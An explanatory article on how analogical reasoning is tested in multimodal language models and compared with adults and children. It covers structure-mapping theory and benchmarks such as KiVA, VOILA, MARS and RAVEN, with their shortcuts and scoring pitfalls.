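# Analogical reasoning in multimodal language models and how it is measured against human performance

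## What an analogy is and how a language model takes in a picture

An analogy applies a relation from one case to another. The simplest form has four terms, as in "A is to B as C is to what?", and psychologists have long used such problems to study reasoning in adults and children. AI researchers now give the same kind of problem to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input and are called vision-language models in many papers. The problems use pictures of everyday objects, grids of coloured cells, or rows of shapes with a gap to fill, and researchers compare the model's score with people's scores. This comparison is hard to interpret because a solver can often reach the right answer without understanding the relation.

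One red cup is to two red cups as one blue shoe is to what? Most people would say two blue shoes, but a solver might also say two red cups because that came second in the first pair. The first answer applies the change in the cups to the shoe, while the second copies the cups and ignores the change.

### Structure-mapping

An analogy depends on the same relation holding within each of its two sides, not on how much the sides resemble each other. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) illustrated this with arithmetic in *Structure-Mapping*. In 3:6::2:4, it matters that the second number in each pair is twice the first, not how many features 3 shares with 2. That analogy is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 is much more like 2 than like 200.

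In Gentner's alternative, structure-mapping theory, a person represents a situation as objects and statements about those objects. A statement about one object, such as RED(cup), is an attribute, and a statement linking two or more, such as REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun), is a relation. To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects of the familiar case (the base) with those of the new one (the target), then carries statements from the base to the target. The person discards attributes, tries to preserve relations, and, when there are many relations to choose from, prefers those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

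Her main example compares the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus in the place of the sun and the electron in the place of the planet. The fact that the planet revolves around the sun carries over to the atom, but the fact that the sun is yellow does not. Systematicity explains why only one of two relations with the same form carries over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass carries over. Mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and orbit, in which a change to one changes the others, and heat is not part of that system.

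This gives two kinds of similarity. Relational similarity is similarity in how things stand to each other, whatever the things are. Surface similarity is similarity in the things themselves, such as their colour, shape or kind. A comparison can have both, as when an astronomer says that another star system is like ours, and Gentner calls that literal similarity. If only the relations match, the comparison is an analogy. She calls a comparison based on attributes alone a mere appearance match, such as saying that a sunflower looks like the sun. She thought such matches had little explanatory power and left them out of the rest of her paper, but anyone testing a machine has to consider them, because an answer like "two red cups" is a mere appearance match.

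Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, still describes analogy as one system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. But the theory assumes that the solver has already represented the situation in a particular way, and there is usually more than one way to do so. The change from one cup to two cups could be "add one", "double it" or "make it two". All three give two blue shoes when applied to one blue shoe, but they give four, six and two when applied to three. So a correct answer to the cup problem doesn't show which relation the solver had in mind.

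### The steps of a solution

*Isolating the Components of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1978) breaks solving an analogy into steps, using this problem: "Four score and seven years ago" is to Lincoln as "I'm not a crook" is to (a) Nixon or (b) Capone. The solver first encodes each term, or identifies what it is. The solver then infers the relation between the first two terms (Lincoln said it), maps the first term to the third (both are quotations), applies the relation to the options (Nixon said this one), and responds. If no option fits exactly, the solver may add a step to justify the best one. For the cups, the solver perceives the objects, infers that there is now one more, maps cup to shoe, and applies "one more" to the shoe.

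Sternberg had evidence that people do something like this. He showed subjects the first part of a problem, let them press a button when they had absorbed it, and then timed them on the whole problem. Subjects who had already studied the first two terms had inferred the relation before the timing began, so the time they saved estimates how long that step takes. His best model accounted for 92% of the variance in solution times on schematic pictures, 86% on verbal problems and 80% on geometric ones. The method depends on the times for the steps adding up, which they did only approximately.

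Human response times are not evidence that a neural network passes through the same stages, but the stages are still useful for testing a solver on each part of the job. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) does this with pictures of household objects and toys. The solver sees an object change and says what changed, such as its colour or number. A solver who gets that right then says how it changed. Finally, the solver picks the picture that shows the same change in a new object. Solvers who failed an earlier question still get this one, because they might see the answer without being able to put the rule into words. Relation inference is working out what changed between A and B, or what rule several examples share. Rule application is carrying out a known rule on a new case.

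### Near and far analogies

Some analogies ask for a longer jump than others. Du and Sun (2026), in *Effects of generating versus evaluating distant analogies on subsequent relational integration*, give a clear pair. "Furnace is to coal as woodstove is to wood" is a near analogy: both devices burn fuel, and they even look somewhat alike. "Furnace is to coal as stomach is to food" is a far one, because "burns" no longer works and the solver has to find something more abstract, such as taking material in and transforming it. The two kinds are ends of a continuum. The cup problem lies toward the near end. A far version might run: one red cup is to two red cups as a solo is to what? (A duet.)

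This distinction affects what a test covers. In the ARC-AGI series, the best-known grid puzzles for AI systems, the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, class most of these puzzles as near analogies because the rules concern things like colour, position and count. This is a slightly different sense of "near" from Du and Sun's. Their own 200 puzzles use the same format but take their rules from the world outside the grid, so a red square that could be just a red square in ARC-AGI may be best seen as hot water or a candle. In one puzzle, the coloured cells stand for rings that drop onto a column and stop at a height that depends on their inner diameter.

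### The relational shift in children

Young children tend to match objects before they match relations, a change Gentner named the relational shift. The classic demonstration is a sticker game in *Two Forces in the Development of Relational Similarity* (Gentner, Rattermann and colleagues, 1995). The experimenter and the child each had a row of three objects, arranged by size. The child closed his eyes while the experimenter hid a sticker under one object in each row. She then lifted an object in her own row to show where her sticker was, and the child had to find his, which was always under the object with the same relative size and position. If hers was under the biggest object, so was his.

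In the easy version, the object in the matching position also looked like hers. In the hard version, which the researchers call cross-mapped, the object that looked like hers was in the wrong position. The researchers also varied how interesting the objects were. Some children played with plain clay pots and boxes, and others with a pot of silk flowers, a toy house, a mug and a toy car.

With the interesting objects, three-year-olds found the sticker 85% of the time in the easy version but only 32% in the hard version, where they chose the lookalike 42% of the time. Plain objects tempted them less, and they found the sticker 54% of the time in the hard version. Five-year-olds did much better on the hard version (95% with plain objects, 68% with interesting ones), though the lookalikes still led to some mistakes. Each figure comes from only a dozen children, but the pattern is consistent.

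One view, associated with the psychologist Graeme Halford, is that children improve between three and five because their capacity to process information grows. Gentner and colleagues think the change is mostly in knowledge, and they tested this by teaching 24 three-year-olds to call the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby. Scores on the hard version rose to 89% with plain objects and 79% with interesting ones, about the level of five-year-olds. Nonsense names such as "jiggy" and "fantan" did not help, so having names was not enough. This is good evidence that three-year-olds can handle the relation once something draws their attention to it. It does not rule out Halford's account, which allows that knowledge can group information into larger chunks and so reduce the processing load.

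Researchers have also disagreed about whether the shift is real, partly because of the wrong answers offered in one test. Goswami and Brown found in 1989 that children as young as three completed picture analogies correctly and rarely chose the lookalike. Rattermann and Gentner (1998), in *More evidence for a relational shift in the development of analogy*, collected similarity ratings for those pictures and found that the supposed lookalikes did not look much alike, so the test could not detect children who were matching by appearance. When they fixed this, four- and five-year-olds often chose the lookalike, and this error became rarer with age.

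Later work challenges the idea of a fixed timetable. *Transformations and Transfer* reports four experiments with a total of 168 three- and four-year-olds, who reasoned well about relations when the task involved cause and effect. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a toy that played music depending on whether two blocks were the same or different. Children in the United States succeed at this task as toddlers, do worse at about three, and recover by four. Children in China show no such dip. South Korean three-year-olds fell in between, with scores of 58% and 60%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing, and four-year-olds scored 79% and 85%. Carstensen and colleagues suggest that the ability is present early and that children learn from their language and surroundings whether to expect objects or relations to matter. If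 so, a child who picks the lookalike may still be able to see the relation. The same ambiguity arises when models choose between an object match and a relational match, as in *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026).

### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the whole sequence of vectors to predict the next token. To add pictures, developers have to convert them into vectors too. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which has a vision encoder, a projector and the language model.

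The encoder first cuts the image into small squares, or patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and converts that list into a vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that a transformer, the same type of network that underlies language models, then updates each patch's vector using information from all the others. The vector for part of a handle can therefore come to reflect that the handle belongs to a cup. These vectors are the visual tokens. The projector converts them to the format of the language model's word vectors, and the system joins them to the text of the question in a single sequence. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes this sequence as the image tokens followed by the text tokens. The language model then handles both in the same way, having learned from many pairs of images and text how the two go together.

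According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of Google models, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This makes a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 patches. The encoder then averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 by 16 grid, leaving 256 visual tokens, each corresponding to a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Three separate pictures for the cup problem would therefore take up 768 tokens before the question starts. None of these tokens is the word "cup" or "two", whereas the text version includes the word "two".

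For this reason researchers often give a model the same puzzle in more than one form. A grid puzzle is easy to write as a table of numbers, with one digit per colour. If 0 is an empty cell, 2 is red and 1 is blue, a simple version of the cup problem shows a grid with one 2 turning into a grid with two 2s, and then a grid with one 1. If a model fails on the table, the cause can't be that it misread an image. But the model receives the table row by row, so a cell and the one directly below it are a full row apart in the sequence, and shapes that are obvious in a picture become hard to find. Some of the *ARCANA* puzzles require the solver to recognise the outline of a cat and recolour its eyes, ears and tail. Chen and colleagues expected models to do better on puzzles of that kind when they got pictures along with the numbers, and their tests confirmed it. The difference in score between the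 text and image versions of a problem is called the modality gap, and either version can score higher.

### Chance level and shortcuts

Chance level is the average score of a solver who guesses. It is 25% with one right option out of four and 33% with one out of three, the figures Yiu and colleagues use for their questions. These figures don't count an extra option, "Doesn't apply". A solver who guessed evenly among all the options, including that one, would average 20% and 25%. If the solver has to produce the answer, chance level is close to zero. For example, there are a billion ways to fill a three-by-three grid with ten colours.

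A solver that beats chance is using some information in the problem, but it may be the wrong information. A shortcut is a cue that yields the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. If the options for the cup problem are two blue shoes, two red cups and a green hat, a solver can answer correctly by picking the only option with a blue shoe in it, without considering any relation. Adding two more options, one blue shoe and three blue shoes, prevents this shortcut, though perhaps not every other.

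Memory is another possible shortcut, and it was central to an early dispute about language models, which Gentner's encyclopedia entry describes. A 2023 study by Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI, did well on a set of analogy problems compared with people. Lewis and Mitchell then tried GPT-3 and GPT-4 on similar problems that were not in the training data, and the models did substantially worse than people. Both models are long out of date, but whether a right answer shows that the solver grasped the relation is just as much a question for newer models and for problems made of pictures. If Gentner and colleagues had given the three-year-olds only the easy version of the sticker task, with the silk flowers and the toy car, they would have recorded a score of 85% and could not have known that the children were mostly following the flowers and the car.

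## Completing analogies made of pictures

In the sticker game, the object each child picked showed what the child was following. A model's wrong answer to a picture analogy is harder to interpret, because the model may have misidentified the objects, misidentified the change, or identified the change but failed to apply it to a new object. KiVA, the test with household objects and toys from Yiu and colleagues, has separate questions for these steps, and the researchers gave them to adults, children aged three to five, and models.

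### Everyday objects in KiVA

Each KiVA problem shows one of five types of change. An object can turn red, green or blue, double or halve in size, rotate by 90 or 180 degrees, or flip into its mirror image. In the fifth type, the number of objects rises or falls by one or two. The five types have 14 variants in total, with 100 examples of each.

Suppose one toy car becomes two. The first question is what changed, and the options always include "no change". The second is how it changed, with options such as "one more" and "two more". The options for the last question are three before-and-after pairs of a new object, such as a mug.

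Yiu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1, the open models LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, 250 adults, and 42 children. The adults covered the whole set of problems between them, and each child did ten. The adults were nearly perfect at every step and on every type of change. The children were above chance at all three steps and did slightly worse on rotation than on the other types of change.

The models did well only on the first question, where GPT-4V, o1 and MANTIS beat the children at recognising a change of colour or a rotation. Their scores fell when they had to say how the object had changed, and fell again when they had to pick the matching pair. On that last question, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better than guessing. The best model, o1, did well on colour and size but worse than the children on number and reflection. It tended to fail on the problems that children got wrong and that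 adults took longest to solve. The models did no better when asked to check their answers, write code for the change, or study solved examples first.

One possible cause of the errors is that the models mixed up the objects, since a single problem has eight pictures. The model o1 scored higher on colour, size and number when the example and the three options were shown as four separate images instead of one, but not on rotation or reflection, so crowding can't fully explain its errors on those two.

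Yiu and colleagues also gave the models the correct rule for a tenth of the number, rotation and reflection problems, but the models still often picked the wrong pair. They conclude that knowing a rule does not reliably lead to applying it. That may be right, but the last question also requires the solver to see what changed in each of the three options. A model that can't tell a clockwise turn from an anticlockwise one in the example will have the same difficulty with the options, even if it knows the rule. When the researchers substituted problems in which nothing changed, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change every time, which is further evidence that some models perceived the images poorly. Two later tests, *VisAnalog* (2026) and *CARV* (2026), are relevant to the same step and use analogies that combine several changes.

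Answering the first two questions helps people with the last one. Without them, another group of adults was about as accurate but slower, and another group of children picked the right pair less often. So the children's scores on the last question include some benefit from having just talked about the change. For o1, the first two questions helped with rotation, hurt with reflection and made no difference to number.

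A harder version, KiVA-adults, deals with the ambiguity in the cup problem, where several rules give the same answer. The new object starts with a different number, size, colour or orientation from the object in the example, so a solver who copies the end state gets the wrong answer. None of the ten children who tried it beat chance. Adults still scored nearly perfectly, and o1 came close to them only on colour.

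### KiVA scores since then

Newer models have done better, though unevenly. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 700 KiVA problems in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | What changed | How it changed | Picking the match | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
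| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 35.1 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct match more often than it correctly described how the object had changed, so the steady decline that Yiu and colleagues saw does not hold for all models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the change as well as Gemini did but picked the correct match little more often than chance.

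The last column gives a rough check on whether success on one question is related to success on the others. If they were independent, the chance of getting all three right would be the product of the three scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is 0.993 × 0.810 × 0.393, or 31.6%, and the actual figure is 30.7%. For GPT-4o the product is 34.6% and the actual figure is 35.1%. These two models were apparently no more likely to pick the right match on problems where they had described the change correctly. For Gemini the product is 71% and the actual figure is 76%, so its correct answers did tend to occur on the same problems.

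Das and colleagues also added a separate step that detected the type of change and passed the result to the model as a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on picking the match rose from 39.3% to 57.0%, while its score on describing the change stayed about the same (81% to 82%). This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that supplying the rule helped little. Perhaps the newer model could see the options well enough to use a rule it was given, but did not apply the rule it had worked out itself.

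The models had three attempts at each step, which can raise scores if one correct attempt is enough. KiVA is public, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on it. Their study had no human participants. It also did not split the scores by type of change, so the results don't show whether rotation and reflection are still the hard cases. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

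*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Veo 3, Google's video generator, on 50 KiVA problems for each of four types of change. Veo 3 draws the missing picture instead of choosing it from a set of options. It did well on colour and size but scored below a third on reflection and rotation, which the researchers attributed to a systematic bias. A third is the chance level for picking from three options, so it is only a rough benchmark for drawings. For example, a system that always drew the object the same way up would score zero on rotation without guessing.

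A special-purpose network can nearly solve KiVA. *The Third Perception Test Challenge* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues) describes a 2025 competition that included the test as a guest track. The second-placed entry scored 95.9%, with 100% on the two easier levels and 95% on a third level that combines changes. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) explains its simple design. A small vision network with 22.7 million parameters takes in a before-and-after pair and turns the change into a vector. It does the same for each option and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the first. The entrant trained it on a stream of new problems generated with KiVA's own code.

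This network cannot describe what it does in words and can do no other task. Its 100% score shows that the pictures contain all the information needed to solve the analogies, including those that use rotation and reflection. It also means that a high score on KiVA is weak evidence of general ability in any system that has practised on the same few changes. The language models of 2024 presumably had no such practice, so their scores on colour and size are better evidence of general ability than the network's score.

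### Answering without options in VOILA

In *VOILA*, the solver has to work out the fourth picture with no options to choose from. Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2025) made the pictures with an image generator and threw out the ones that didn't match their descriptions. Every picture shows one to four people or animals of one kind doing something, so its three properties are number, subject and action.

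For example, two dogs walking are to four dogs swimming as one cat walking is to what? The number goes up by two, the subject stays the same within each pair, and walking becomes swimming, so the answer is three cats swimming. The number, subject and action must all be correct. With four numbers, 14 subjects and 13 actions, there are 728 possible answers, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right.

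These are near analogies, and in one respect they are easier than they look. When a subject or action changes, the third picture always starts with the same value as the first. For example, if walking becomes swimming in the first pair, it also does in the second. The solver can therefore copy "swimming" from the second picture and "cats" from the third, and needs to calculate only the number.

The harder version adds irrelevant changes. For example, two dogs reading are to four cats reading as one rabbit walking is to three of any subject walking. The number increases by two and the action stays the same, but the change from dogs to cats gives no rule for changing the rabbit, so any subject is correct. The number can also be irrelevant, as when the rule would subtract three from two and give a negative count.

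A model completes four stages: it describes the three pictures, states what changed between the first and second, works out what the fourth should show, and, if it can, generates that picture. Each stage after the first uses the model's own answer from the previous stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, which received the pictures as three separate images, and for Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which received them in one collage. People answered only the third stage.

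| Stage | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, irrelevant changes | Llama 3.2, plain | Llama 3.2, irrelevant changes | People, plain | People, irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the pictures | 78.5 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 68.3 | – | – |
| Identify the relation | 38.6 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Work out the fourth | 29.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| Generate the fourth | 20.8 | 4.9 | – | – | – | – |

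These were the best scores on each version. Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, described the pictures about as well as GPT-4o but solved 5% of the plain problems and under 1% of the others. People did about equally well on both versions.

The human participants saw example questions and chose each property from a list, so the test wasn't really open-ended for them. Yilmaz and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap by giving GPT-4o two worked examples and the same kind of lists. It scored 6.8% on the version with irrelevant changes, up from 0.9% when it answered directly without this help, but most of the gap remained.

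Human scores near 70% also look low for problems this simple. On the version with irrelevant changes, people got the number right 94% of the time, the action 91% and the subject 82%. The subjects include man and senior man, and dog, wolf and fox, so some of the errors were probably failures to recognise what a generated picture was meant to show. The human score would then underestimate how well people handle the relations.

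To find where GPT-4o went wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answers to earlier steps. With correct descriptions of the pictures, it identified 97% of the relations, up from 43%. So its errors on relations came mostly from misreading the pictures, since misreading either of the first two can make it get the relation between them wrong. Even when it was also given the correct relations, it worked out the fourth picture only 17% of the time.

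Yilmaz and colleagues take the 17% to show that GPT-4o struggles to apply a relation it knows. But they ran this experiment on the version with irrelevant changes, where 12 of the 19 kinds of problem have a property whose right answer is "any". For example, a model told that "dog" became "cat" has to answer "cat" if the third picture also shows a dog, and "any" if it doesn't. This rule is as much a convention of the test as an analogy. Llama 3.2 followed it better than the other rules, which is why it did better on this version even though everyone else found it harder. GPT-4o's 29% on the plain version is fairer evidence against it, since no such convention applies there and people got 70%.

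Even so, GPT-4o did much worse with images than with written descriptions of them, scoring 22% against 49% on the plain version, which gave no explanation of the rules. Putting the three images into one collage cut its best score on that version from 29% to 19%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Mixing words and pictures in MARS

KiVA and VOILA problems contain everything the solver needs. Other analogies require knowledge of the world, and these can mix words with pictures. Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known set, MARS, in 2023. Its problems come from a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts in the form "thing, relation, thing", such as "eagle, instance of, bird". Two facts with the same relation make an analogy, and the solver never sees the relation.

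The analogies come in three formats. In one, the first pair is two pictures and the third term is a word. In another, the first pair is two words and the third term is a picture. In the third, the first and third terms are pictures and the second is a word. For example, a picture of an eagle is to the word "bird" as a picture of biscuits is to what? To answer, the solver has to recognise the eagle and the biscuits, guess that the relation is "is a kind of", and know what biscuits are a kind of.

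Guo, Cao and colleagues tested multimodal language models on MARS in *Can Multimodal Large Language Model Think Analogically?* (2024). Earlier systems, built to fill in missing words or facts, had reached about 30%. LLaVA, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.4%, InternVL 2 scored 45.7%, and VisualGLM scored 6.2%. The researchers then trained LLaVA further, first on the facts in the knowledge graph and then on the question format, and its score rose to 56.2%.

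These numbers are hard to compare because, by default, the untrained models answered without options, while the prompts for the trained model listed ten. Also, when Guo and colleagues removed both rounds of training from their own set-up, it scored 1.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the 43.4% for off-the-shelf LLaVA.

They also asked the models to name the hidden relation. LLaVA named it 25.6% of the time and solved the analogy 43.4% of the time. For mPLUG-Owl 2, another open model, the figures were 8.1% and 36.1%. So in many cases these models solved the analogy without being able to name the relation. Some of this gap may be due to wording, since a relation can have several names. Some of it probably arises because a model can guess the answer from the third term alone, without finding the relation. A model shown biscuits might well say "food" without looking at the eagle.

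MARS problems mostly link nouns, so Guo and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 problems that pair verbs with objects, such as "scrub is to brush as stir is to spoon". The second term was a picture and the other two were words, a format that was not in their model's training data. GPT-4 got 68.0%, and the further-trained LLaVA came close.

### Choosing an answer or producing one

Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores. If a solver knows the answer to a fraction k of the problems and guesses evenly among n options on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/n. With three options, k = (3s − 1)/2. For the 2026 KiVA scores on picking the match, this gives a k of about 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude's guesses also included the fourth option, "doesn't apply", its k would be about 19%.

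The assumption is too simple, because a solver can know part of the answer. Suppose the options in the cup problem are one, two or three blue shoes. A solver who sees that the number of cups went up, but not by how much, can rule out one shoe and guess between the other two, for a score of 50%. By the formula, that score would mean the solver knows the answer a quarter of the time, when in fact it has found only part of the relation. VOILA gives no credit for partial knowledge. On the plain version, GPT-4o got the number right 66% of the time, the subject 66% and the action 49%, but all three together only 29%. The gap between that 29% and GPT-4o's 55% on KiVA isn't simply the effect of removing the options, since a KiVA problem changes one thing and a VOILA problem can change three.

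Guo and colleagues made the better comparison with MARS by keeping the problems the same and changing the format. The models without extra training did worse with options than without them, even though the options included the right answer. The model that had trained on lists of options did better than the others and came close to human performance. In a third format, the model had to judge whether a complete analogy was true or false. Even the trained model did badly, because it tended to answer "true" whatever the analogy. Any score therefore depends partly on how well the model handles the format.

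Open answers are usually harder to grade accurately than multiple-choice answers. In MARS, the recorded answer to the biscuits problem is "food", and the trained LLaVA's answer, "baked good", was marked wrong. In another problem, cobra is to snake as coffee is to what, the recorded answer is "plant", and the model's answer, "beverage", was also marked wrong. Guo and colleagues consider both of the model's answers reasonable and suggest that its true performance may be higher than its score. They also used software to replace each answer with the most similar entry in the knowledge graph, which corrects small differences in wording but can also turn a vague answer into a right one. Without this step, the trained model scored 54.4% instead of 56.2%.

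If people and models make up their own analogies, there is no recorded answer. Bueno, Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Spatial Intuitions of Humans and Large Language and Multimodal Models in Analogies*, found that models differed significantly from people in how they abstracted spatial concepts, which doesn't necessarily mean the models made mistakes.

GPT-4o graded all the answers in VOILA, including its own. Yilmaz and colleagues compared it with a human judge on 180 responses, and the two agreed on 90% to 94% of complete answers, depending on the stage. In the sample of 50 answers for the third stage, GPT-4o passed two that the human had failed and failed two that the human had passed, so the errors cancelled out. For a model that is nearly always wrong, such errors would tend to raise the score, because there are many wrong answers to pass by mistake and few right ones to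 fail. Several models scored under 1% on the harder version, so GPT-4o can't have passed wrong answers often, but a gap of a few points between two low scores may not mean much.

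## Raven's matrices and Bongard problems

A single before-and-after pair often fits several rules, as the cup problem fit both "add one" and "double it". Raven's matrices and Bongard problems give the solver more examples. In a Raven's matrix, the solver works out what changes along the rows of a grid and supplies the missing picture. In a Bongard problem, the solver describes in words how two groups of pictures differ.

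### A matrix with two rules

The psychologist John Raven published his matrices in 1938. Each one is a three-by-three grid with the bottom-right cell empty, and the solver usually picks the missing picture from a set of options. Here is a simple example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one circle | two triangles | three squares |
| Row 2 | one triangle | two squares | three circles |
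| Row 3 | one square | two circles | ? |

One rule is that the number of shapes goes from one to two to three across each row. The other is that each row uses the circle, the triangle and the square, in some order. The third row already uses the square and the circle, so the answer is three triangles. A solver who notices only the number rule can't choose between three triangles and three squares.

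Even here, more than one rule gives the answer of three triangles. The number could go up by one each time, or the third cell could hold the sum of the one and two triangles in the first two cells.

Psychologists use matrices to measure fluid intelligence, which *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) defines as perceiving relations, reasoning abstractly and solving new problems without relying on prior knowledge. The puzzles use shapes such as circles and triangles, which require no vocabulary and little schooling, so the scores should depend less on what a person has learned. This only works if the puzzles are new to the solver. *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier AI research for training networks on large sets of matrices and then testing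 them on more matrices of the same kind.

### RAVEN and the answer-choice shortcut

Programs generate those large sets. The best-known set is RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. Its program works with five attributes: number, position, shape, size and colour (in practice, shades of grey). An attribute can stay constant along a row, go up or down in steps, follow a sum or difference, or take three values that each appear once per row. The program chooses a layout and some rules, fills in the grid, and adds seven wrong answers to the right one.

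The wrong answers gave the right one away. The program made each of them by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the options for a matrix are:

- three grey triangles
- two grey triangles
- three grey circles
- three black triangles

Of the four answer options, three have three shapes, three have triangles, and three are grey. A solver that takes the most common value of each attribute gets the correct answer, three grey triangles, without looking at the matrix. Researchers call such a solver context-blind, and a network trained on RAVEN can learn to work this way.

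I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN, generates the answer options with a different algorithm that balances their attribute values. A balanced set for the same matrix would be three grey triangles, two grey triangles, three grey circles and two grey circles. Each number and each shape appears twice, so counting values doesn't favour any option. With eight options, a third attribute can vary in the same way.

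Another solution is to remove the options. Urgun and Arı (2025), in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, gave four models written descriptions of 1,200 matrices from RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version of RAVEN, and asked them to specify the missing picture. GPT-4.1 Mini did best when answering in one go, with 46.9%, and Llama 3.3 got 32.6%. These are the best of five runs, so typical scores would be lower. Llama's explanations scored 8.3 out of 10 on average and GPT-4.1 Mini's only 3.1, so the quality of a model's explanations was a poor indicator of how well it could solve the puzzles.

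### Models on RAVEN, as pictures and as text

Cao and colleagues included 560 RAVEN matrices in VCog-Bench, an early comparison of multimodal models with people. Random guessing among the eight options would score 12.5%. When the models received the matrix and the options as separate images, Claude 3 Opus scored 11.6%, GPT-4V 13.8% and GPT-4o 19.2%. A prompt that led the model through the rows and then the options raised GPT-4o's score to 25.9%. The human score was 84.4%, but it came from college students in the original RAVEN study, who saw only examples that were easy to make out.

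The gap was also large on four-option matrices designed by psychologists. GPT-4o answered 30.2% correctly, while 659 people aged 11 to 33 averaged 69.2%.

GPT-4o's score on RAVEN rose to 38.8% when the options were given as written descriptions, and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 42.9%. Words may be easier for a model to compare than pictures. But these were original RAVEN matrices, where the most common values among the options can reveal the answer, and written descriptions would also make those values easier to spot.

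Models do far better when the whole matrix is text. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a harder extension of I-RAVEN, but it also reports results on I-RAVEN matrices with one object per cell, written out as attribute values. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 92.6% at its high reasoning setting, and DeepSeek R1 solved 80.6%. GPT-4 solved 93.2% with 21 prompts per matrix and 74.8% with seven. Because the matrices were already encoded as values, the scores show only that the models could find and apply the rules once they had the right values.

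In 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models on images of 140 original RAVEN matrices, 20 for each of seven layouts. They ran each model once. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the models and the average of all ten.

| Layout of each cell | Qwen3-VL-235B | Gemini 3 Pro | GLM 4.6V | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure in the centre | 55 | 55 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 29 |
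| Grid of four positions | 45 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 31 |
| Grid of nine positions | 65 | 65 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| One figure inside another | 40 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 24 |
| Small grid inside a figure | 40 | 35 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Left and right halves | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Upper and lower halves | 50 | 25 | 45 | 40 | 15 | 24 |
| All layouts | 49 | 40 | 36 | 28 | 22 | 25 |

Haznitrama and colleagues give the human score as 81% and Cao and colleagues give it as 84%, though both cite the same RAVEN study. The best model scores more than 30 points below either figure. The shortcut in the options can't have helped most of these models much, since a solver that used it well would score far higher than 25%.

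The models did about as well with nine positions as with a single figure, so crowded cells don't seem to be the main difficulty. They did worse on layouts with two parts, averaging 22% against 30% for the other three. Each part of these layouts can follow its own rules, so the solver has to keep two sets of features apart, which requires binding. But a single matrix changes a score in the table by five percentage points, so many of the differences could be noise. For example, GPT-5 scored 5% with left and right halves and 40% with upper and lower halves, though the second is nearly the same puzzle turned on its side.

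The text version has 200 matrices made of strings. The rules involve features such as the number of vowels, the length of the string, or whether the first character is a digit. Choosing from eight options, GPT-5 scored 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 56% and Grok 4 Fast 69%. The nine people who tried these puzzles averaged 43%. When the solver had to write the missing string, GPT-5 rose to 60.5%, while Claude fell to 38.5% and Grok to 55.5%. People averaged about 44%.

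People did much better on the images, while these three models did much better on the text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models, not the task, account for the lower scores on images. This conclusion is too strong because the text puzzles are not the image puzzles written out. Counting vowels in a string differs from comparing shapes and is tedious for people, so the difference in scores is not strictly a modality gap. The I-RAVEN results are better evidence that seeing is the harder part for models, though they come from different models.

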